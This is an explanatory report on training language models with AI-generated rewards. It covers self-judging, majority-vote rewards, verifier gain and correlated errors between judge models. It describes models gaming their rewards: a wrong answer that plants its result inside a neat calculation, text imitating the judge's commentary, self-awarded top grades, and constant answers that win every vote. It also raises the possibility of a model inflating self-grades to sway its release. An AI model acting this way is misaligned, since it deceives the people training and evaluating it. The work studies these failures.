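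Writing its own solution first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. In the LiveCodeBench test, which involved no training, a judge chose one of 16 programs by Qwen3 1.7B for each problem. When Qwen3 1.7B judged its own programs, the gap grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the one it chose from 16, while the share of programs that really worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Writing its own solution first widened this judge's gap slightly, to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. When Qwen3 8B was the judge, writing a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

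Comparing answers for agreement doesn't work for open-ended questions, because two good essays on the same subject won't match. The judge has to decide how good an answer is instead, and that decision can again depend on how convincing the answer looks.

A written reference can still help if it is good enough. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2026) found that using leading models' answers as references made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that high-quality references, such as human-written ones, also helped stronger judges. Models trained on their own verdicts improved more when they judged with references than without them. But these references came from a better source than the judge, and a weak judge's own essay would be a much poorer standard.

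Several judges can also miss the same errors in open-ended work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the scores of small Qwen3 judges that had learned to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored without reasoning, the training reward rose but gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell, which revealed the problem. When the judges used reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, because the Llama model had learned a type of answer that misled both gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen3 judges. These answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and rated the Llama model's creative writing above that of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A better judge can make the failure harder to notice because outside judges' scores also rise.

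### When the model can reason

The July 2026 results come from an unfavourable case. When the writer could reason, its accuracy was much higher and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The inflation also did not appear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

When Gemma 3 12B was trained on its own verdicts on GSM8K answers, its pass rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 24%. Answers also grew longer in those three runs. A Qwen judge checked two of those runs and accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35% before training. The pass rate didn't rise in the other two runs, which used the same training procedure, so a single run without a rise is weak evidence that a training loop is safe.

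Longer training can bring the problem back even when the model reasons well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also used GSM8K and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but let it work through each problem. After each solution, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the log probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. A frozen copy of the model worked about as well as the judge as one that changed during training.

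They then trained the model for much longer, and the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. One of the resulting answers shows the kind of error the judge had come to accept. In the problem, Danny orders two burgers at $3.20 each, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40. How much more must he spend to reach an $18 minimum? His order costs $15, so he needs another $3. The model gave the answer as 12 while it was still restating the problem. It then put the cost of the order at $18 and calculated the remainder as 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The answer has numbered steps, a calculation and a clearly marked result, but the calculation reaches 12 only because the model had already put 12 into it.

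Other late answers repeated the result many times or insisted that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Adding three other small models as judges and averaging their rewards made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. An average rises whenever any judge approves more strongly, so it shares the weakness of the voting rules above.

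At 90% accuracy, the gap can't exceed 10 points. But once training starts to reward convincing errors, accuracy falls and the limit rises by the same amount.

Stronger models and harder problems show the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The reward came from a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the feedback came from an AI but not from the model being trained. Both models could reason. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. It then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

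The model had learned to add text imitating the judge's commentary to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Removing the judge's reasoning made accuracy decline faster, as did having it compare two solutions instead of scoring one. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without true answers couldn't see when accuracy peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

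### When the model writes its own grade

In all these experiments, the model had to change its answers to earn more approval. In a 2025 experiment, the model's output included a grade for its own work, and that grade was the reward, so the model could raise its reward without changing its answer. This is called wireheading, when an agent tampers with the measurement of its success instead of doing the task. It differs from exploiting a badly chosen goal. For example, a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points still receives an accurate count of its points.

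A short proof shows why wireheading, here always claiming the highest grade, earns a model more reward than grading itself honestly. Suppose the highest grade earns a reward of 1 and honest grades earn 0.6 on average, because the model can't do the task perfectly. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, always claiming the highest grade earns 1 / (1 − γ) in total and honest grading earns 0.6 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, these totals are 10 and 6. Claiming the highest grade earns more for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, unless honest work already earns the highest grade every time.

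The experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with a simple form of reinforcement learning on three tasks: identifying the sentiment of a text, arithmetic and writing summaries. When the models' own grades set the reward, both soon gave themselves the highest grade, 10, while their work mostly didn't improve. They inflated their grades most on summaries, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Mistral learned the arithmetic task while inflating its grades, so a rising grade doesn't rule out real progress.

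GRPO cancels out a bonus that every answer receives, but it wouldn't remove the model's incentive to score itself highly. If a model sometimes gives itself a 7 and sometimes a 10, it gets a higher reward for the 10, so training makes the 10 more likely even if the two answers are equally good.

In another condition, the models still graded their work, but the grades had no effect on the reward. Most of the inflation disappeared, although the models remained somewhat overconfident. The result might not hold for a model that understands how people use its grades, since it could inflate them to influence, for example, a decision about its release. If the grades don't affect the reward, the developer also needs another source of reward.

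## When can a model learn from its own majority answer?

A model can supply its own training signal without judging its answers. It answers the same question many times, and training treats the most frequent final answer as correct. This majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so a confident tone or tidy working doesn't increase it. The vote removes most slips because they vary between attempts, but a false belief leads to the same wrong answer repeatedly, so that answer usually wins the vote.

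Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out a simple version of the loop. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of questions, normally 16.
2. The model writes 32 solutions to each question.
3. The program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one for each question.
4. Solutions that end in that answer earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. One reinforcement learning update follows, and the updated model writes the solutions in the next round.

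Suppose that nine of 16 solutions give the answer 12, five give 15 and two give 18. Under GRPO, each solution that gives 12 scores about +0.88 and each of the others about −1.13. If the right answer is 15, the update pushes the model away from it. Like the answer-first check in the previous section, the method doesn't work for essays.

### The argument from a single question

More samples don't fix a wrong majority. If a model gives the right answer to a two-answer question 40% of the time, a vote among 15 samples is right about 21% of the time, and a vote among 65 samples only about 5% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a general bound for the two-answer case in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If the model's chance of answering correctly is at least γ below one half, a vote among *m* samples is wrong with probability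 at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²). They also point out that a decisive wrong majority can look very reliable, so the votes alone don't show which majorities are wrong.

Training then makes the leading answer stronger. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition about model collapse in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let *y*\* be the model's most probable answer to a question *x*. If the most frequent sampled answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, the probability π(*y*\* | *x*) converges to 1 as training proceeds. Each update makes *y*\* more likely, and so more likely to win the next vote. If *y*\* is wrong, the reward keeps rising while the probability of a correct answer falls towards zero. Chance can decide a close vote early on, and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model would stop the process sooner, but neither favours the right answer.

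Learning from its own majority answer can still raise a model's accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models improve themselves by "sharpening", or concentrating their probability on answers they already rate highly. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, and a 20% chance on each of another 40, where it usually repeats the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 44%. Complete sharpening would make it always right on the 60 questions and always wrong on the 40, raising its accuracy to 60%.

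In this example, the starting model's majority answers are also 60% accurate. If training on each question didn't affect the others, it could raise the accuracy of single answers to 60% but no higher.

### Gains above the starting majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, found gains that went further. They trained models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the majority answer came from 64 samples, and the model trained on 32 of them. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers before and after training. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

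| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning mode | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B's majority answer among 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Even its single answers became more accurate than its majority answers had been. Some questions must therefore have gone from a wrong majority answer to a right one, contrary to the argument from a single question.

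The Qwen results may overstate how much the models learned from majority voting, since later research found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Their original training data may also have included some of the test questions. The first problem is less of a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by a smaller amount. Training on MATH-500 improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B on other benchmarks, so the model hadn't just settled on answers to the questions it saw.

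### Rise and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three separate sets of mathematics questions and tested it on three competition sets that it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy peaked at about twice the starting level. When it trained on MATH or on older problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the peak was about as high as when the reward was based on true answers.

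On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy that true answers produced, and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. A similar collapse occurred after more than two passes through the MATH training questions.

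A model that gives the same answer to every question always matches its own majority answer, so it earns the highest possible reward regardless of the question. In the failure described in the proposition, the model instead settles on its most likely answer to each question and remains correct wherever that answer is correct.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. After 846 updates, it was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. In one problem, it correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and in another, it reached the correct formula for a wheel's top speed, τ₀/*k*. It still gave 0 as the final answer to both, and both answers earned the full reward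 because all the samples agreed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had described this shortcut a year earlier as a way to fool majority voting.

The model could still do both calculations. Training had changed what it wrote at the end, and the same change worked for every question.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how a model can improve even when many of its majority answers are wrong. Each question contributes a gradient, a proposed adjustment to the model's parameters, and training applies the sum of these gradients to one shared set of parameters. The argument from a single question overlooks this sharing. In the three models they checked, with batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients caused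 the rest.

A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on its own question. The danger is that many wrong answers push the model in the same direction. If 100 gradients of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 10 times as long as one of them, because they largely cancel out. If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as long. In general, the squared length of the sum of *n* gradients is

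*n* × *s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *s* is their typical size and ρ is their average alignment, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

Wilson and colleagues apply this formula to the errors and to the gradients from true answers. Their measure of misdirection, *R*, is the length of the sideways part of the majority-vote update divided by the length of the true-answer update. An *R* of 0 means that the wrong labels haven't turned the update at all. For a batch of *B* questions,

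*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ² / *s*₉²) × [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ₉].

Here ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong. The subscript *e* marks the sideways errors these questions add, and the subscript 9 marks the gradients from true answers.

For the next table, we assume that both kinds of gradient have the same typical size and that the true-answer gradients have an average alignment of 0.02.

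| Wrong majority answers | Alignment of the errors | *R* with 256 questions | *R* with 2,048 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Even an alignment of 0.02 matters in a large batch, because the shared part of the errors builds up while the unrelated parts cancel. *R* falls towards 0 as the batch grows if the errors are unrelated, but it never falls below 0.40 if 40% of the majority answers are wrong and the errors are as aligned as the true signal. With 2,048 questions, the update turns slightly more when 10% of the answers are wrong in a related way than when 40% are wrong in unrelated ways.

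### Measurements on five models

Whether this helps in practice depends on how closely related real errors are. Wilson and colleagues measured this in three Qwen and two Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before any majority-vote training. They scored the same solutions to mathematics problems once by majority vote and once by the true answers, then compared the directions of the two resulting updates using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

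Two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions. Their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. Majority-vote updates matched true-answer updates from different questions almost as well. Their cosine was 0.83 for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 0.84 for two true-answer updates. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest shortfall, at 0.40 compared with 0.44. After a correction for noise from the limited number of questions, the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

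The errors were almost unrelated. In Qwen3 4B, their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. The true-answer gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority, so the 0.02 in the worked example is realistic.

This comparison left out questions on which every solution was right or every solution was wrong, because scoring against the true answers gives no training signal on them. Majority voting still gives a signal on such questions, and it can reward a wrong answer. Including all 256 questions in Qwen3 4B's first batch raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The noise-corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, which suggests these extra errors were also mostly unrelated and would cancel in a larger batch.

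In the same batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct solution. The researchers estimated that the majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a rule

The researchers also tested their explanation by adding mistakes on purpose. They scored solutions by Qwen3 1.7B against the true answers, then reversed some of the rewards. In one version, they chose these rewards at random. In the other, they marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

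| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Noise-corrected cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random reversals | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reversals by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. When about 20% of the rewards were wrong, reversing rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, while reversing them by length removed most of the update's agreement with the true-answer update. When 31% were wrong, reversing by length turned the update slightly away from the true direction.

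If a share ε of the rewards is reversed at random, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its length, so the model learns more slowly. With 30% reversed, the expected update is 40% as long.

### Where true answers still do better

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B twice on the same questions, once with a majority-vote reward and once with true answers. Both runs improved, even though the majority answer was correct on only about a third of the questions in the first batch. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of these and had become wrong on only three of the other 68. The training thus corrected about 20% of the wrong majority answers, nearly three times what repeated sampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on any of the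 MATH-500 problems, so these corrections must have come from training on other questions.

But the run with true answers ended ahead. These are the results on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy of single answers | Accuracy of majority answers among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 74.7% → 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 74.7% → 84.5% |

Majority-vote training gave the model about nine-tenths of the gain in single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. Much of the improvement in this run therefore came from sharpening, and a smaller part came from learning that carried over between questions.

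The researchers doubled the batch to 512 questions and found no clear improvement after 10 steps, which suggests that misdirection within a batch did not cause the difference. Errors may instead build up over time. Majority-vote errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for true-answer updates but above the 0.001 for random rewards. Over the nine steps measured, they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

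The judge–truth gap also widened in the majority-vote run, where the majority-vote reward exceeded the model's accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start and 15 at the end. In the run with true answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Both runs lasted only 26 steps, too few to show whether majority-vote training stays safe over the hundreds of updates after which Shafayat and colleagues saw their model collapse.

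### What predicts a collapse

To look for warning signs, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with a majority-vote reward on 1,024 questions, working with mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The only model that improved was Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text. It improved in both mathematics and science. The other models got worse or collapsed, including Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues had raised the same Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6%, but they trained it on the test questions. Such a gain evidently does not guarantee that the method will work on a separate training set.

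One warning sign was reaching the highest reward quickly in an easier test, where each model trained on only eight mathematics questions with true answers. Llama 3.2 3B came within 1% of its maximum after 55 updates, Qwen2.5 1.5B after 170 and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B after 302. Only the slowest model, Qwen2.5-Math, later improved under majority voting. Llama had largely memorised the answers, while the Qwen models kept learning methods that also worked on other questions.

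Another sign was whether the steps in a solution supported its final answer. OpenAI's o3 judged this, and two other models mostly agreed with its judgments on a small sample. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were unsupported by their steps much more often than Qwen's were. The variety of a model's solutions was a poor guide, since Llama's were more varied than Qwen's.

These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause. To test one possible cause, Rahman and colleagues changed the earlier training of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics questions with full worked reasoning, and it then improved under a majority-vote reward. Fine-tuning on the same questions with only the final write-ups didn't produce substantial gains. Extra training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the reasoning examples more effective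 but couldn't replace them. Earlier training can therefore determine whether a model improves under a majority-vote reward.

Question difficulty also matters. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH questions. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept improving over three passes through the data. They suggest that on hard questions, a model can raise its reward more easily by making its answers agree than by learning to solve the problem. In Wilson and colleagues' run, most majority answers were wrong and the model still improved, so hard questions don't cause immediate failure. But the run lasted only 20 steps, which may have been too few for this shortcut to develop.

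The effect of repetition is less clear. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model returns to the same questions, because the same errors can build up. The model that learned to answer 0 had seen each question about 50 times. But the DAPO run with 16 questions per update peaked before it had gone through the set once. And when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on just 30 competition problems, it settled on one answer to each problem and its accuracy held up. They suspect that the rewards stopped changing the model once all its samples agreed.

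### The pattern of errors matters more than their number

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this idea but also shows its limits. They replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's most frequent wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong labels, so it was learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

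The labels were fixed and Llama saw each question about 15 times, so it had many chances to memorise individual answers. A calculation for a single batch doesn't account for this, so Wilson and colleagues' formula is most useful when the model learns methods that apply to many questions. If the model memorises answers instead, the number of wrong labels still matters.

Errors are most likely to cause trouble when many questions share them. If a model regularly confuses a circle's radius with its diameter, it will be rewarded for the same wrong step on many questions, whereas misreading one geometry problem has little in common with an arithmetic mistake elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail for the same reason in areas with widespread misconceptions, but they tested only mathematics.

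A reward that favours a certain kind of answer, such as short or long solutions, almost by definition pushes the update the same way on every question, as the length rule did. Rewards based on a model's confidence also turned the update measurably away from the true direction. A separate reward model trained on preferences turned it only slightly, with a cosine of 0.982.

This may help explain why the self-judging loop in the previous section went wrong after only two rounds. A judge that accepts any tidy calculation makes the same kind of mistake on every question, while the mistakes in majority voting at first vary from question to question. Once the model finds an answer, such as 0, that wins every vote, majority voting also repeats the same mistake.

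A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether a model's errors are related. The developer also needs some questions with known answers, from enough different topics to show the same mistake recurring.

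## Is a different model a better checker, and how strong must it be?

A model that checks its own answers tends to accept the errors it makes consistently, and a vote among its own samples tends to select them. A different model may not make the same errors, so it could catch ones that the first model repeats. But it may also be worse at the task, and then it will miss some mistakes and reject some correct answers.

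### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues compare judges by verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap, except that the judge and the solver (the model that writes the answers) can be different models.

Suppose a solver gets 60% of its answers right. The table compares four possible judges, with invented error rates.

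| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 95% | 70% | 69% | 67% | 7 |
| A different, equally able model | 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% | 22 |
| A weaker but independent model | 70% | 40% | 66% | 72% | 12 |
| A very weak model | 55% | 50% | 53% | 62% | 2 |

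The equally able model adds three times as much as the self-check. The weaker model also beats the self-check, even though its verdicts are right slightly less often. The solver gets most of its right verdicts by accepting nearly every answer. This is the correct verdict for 60% of the answers, but it filters out few mistakes.

The gain depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. When a judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right change as follows:

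odds after = odds before × TPR / FPR.

The solver's odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The self-check multiplies them by 95/70, or about 1.36, which gives an accuracy of 67%. The weaker judge multiplies them by 70/40, or 1.75, which gives 72%. A judge can therefore make up for being somewhat weaker by making different mistakes from the solver. The very weak judge multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so its verdicts provide almost no information, however independent they are.

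A weaker judge also wastes more work. Suppose the solver has a 60% chance of being right on every question and keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. It then needs 1.2 attempts on average with the self-check and 1.7 with the weaker judge. Lu and colleagues tested this procedure on 144 solver-judge pairs, with up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so more accurately with ten attempts than with three.

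Real solvers are more likely to answer some questions correctly than others. If a solver always gets a certain question wrong, a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers will eventually accept one. The judge helps on such questions only if the developer is willing to leave them unanswered.

### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families. Judges gained least on their own answers and most on answers from other families.

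More accurate models gained no more from checking their own answers than less accurate ones did. They accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families. GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing code in Pombal and colleagues' study is an extreme example.

The self-check was least useful for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a separate check would find little, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the model has already missed. But the phrases don't prove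 that the models really checked their work, since Kang and colleagues found that most of the reasoning after a first answer simply confirms it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity explains the results by converting solutions from 12 of the models into lists of numbers that represent the solutions' meaning, then measuring how close the lists were for each pair of models. The closer a judge's solutions were to the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted. Among pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

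These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one. A model that judges itself always checks a solver of equal strength, while a strong model that judges other families mostly checks weaker solvers, whose mistakes are easier to catch. *Variation in Verification* found that in mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Nearly all 15 judges in the study showed the same trend. Weaker solvers often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

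Family names also don't reliably show how different two models are. The DeepSeek models in Lu and colleagues' study were Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they shared an origin with the Qwen families.

### How to measure whether two models make the same mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of their similarity unless it is corrected for accuracy, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each is right only half the time, the figure is 50%.

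Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure with this correction, called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For multiple-choice questions, it is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With *k* options per question, it is

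*p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance and their accuracies would produce, and 1 is the maximum. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, unlike in older measures that only record whether each model was right.

Suppose two pairs of models answer questions with four options, always with complete confidence, and the models in each pair agree on 75% of the questions. The models in the first pair are each 80% accurate, which gives an expected agreement of about 65% and a CAPA of 0.28. The models in the second pair are each 50% accurate, which gives an expected agreement of 33% and a CAPA of 0.63. The same raw agreement indicates much greater similarity in the weaker pair, because less of it comes from right answers.

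### Judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro twice, once by choosing from the options and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as correct or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

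Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble a capable judge more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. It was 0.60 or higher for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.45 or lower for the four larger ones.

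Earlier research found this pattern when models judged their own answers, and it also appears across whole groups of models. It doesn't require favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the solver will mark the wrong answer as correct whichever model wrote it. Excluding the judge from a ranking of models is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair.

### A weak teacher with different errors

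Differences between models also help when one model's labels train another. In "weak-to-strong" training, a large model learns from a smaller one's labels. Goel and colleagues ran 180 such experiments, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had already trained on each task with correct answers, so they were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students, whose initial accuracy averaged 75.1%.

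After training on the supervisor's labels, the student reached 82.5% accuracy, surpassing the supervisor. It gained most on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the supervisor's initial lead in accuracy, so that lead accounted for much of the raw correlation.

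To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained a version of each student on the correct answers. On test questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had evidently not copied all the supervisor's errors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the version trained on correct answers got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that it had also learned something from the supervisor that it would otherwise have missed. Some of those successes may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model also differ on borderline questions.

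All these results are correlations. To show that differences between models cause the gain, researchers would have to make one model's errors less similar to another's without making it less capable. Goel and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Strong models from different companies tend to share more errors than weak ones do, which may limit the benefit of choosing a strong judge from another company.

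In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 open models and ten options for most questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

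The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair contributed to their agreement. On Helm, predicted agreement rose by about 2 points if both models came from the same company, and by about 13 points, to 74%, if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Origin mattered more among the open models, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, compared with about 5 for accuracy.

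Even models from different companies sometimes make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information that linked the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though CAPA corrects for accuracy.

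The cause of this trend is still unclear. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it seemed to appear in Mamba models too, despite their different internal design. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake.

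Commercial models can have highly correlated errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting probably exaggerates the overlap. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and that shared error is weak evidence about whether one model would notice a mistake in another's reasoning.

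### Strength against difference

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that puts strength and difference on the same scale. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the false-positive rates of two judges, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on false claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

*f*₁ × *f*₂ + ρ × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)) × √(*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

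The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The first judge accepts 20% of false claims throughout the next table, and only the second judge changes.

| Second judge's false-positive rate | Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

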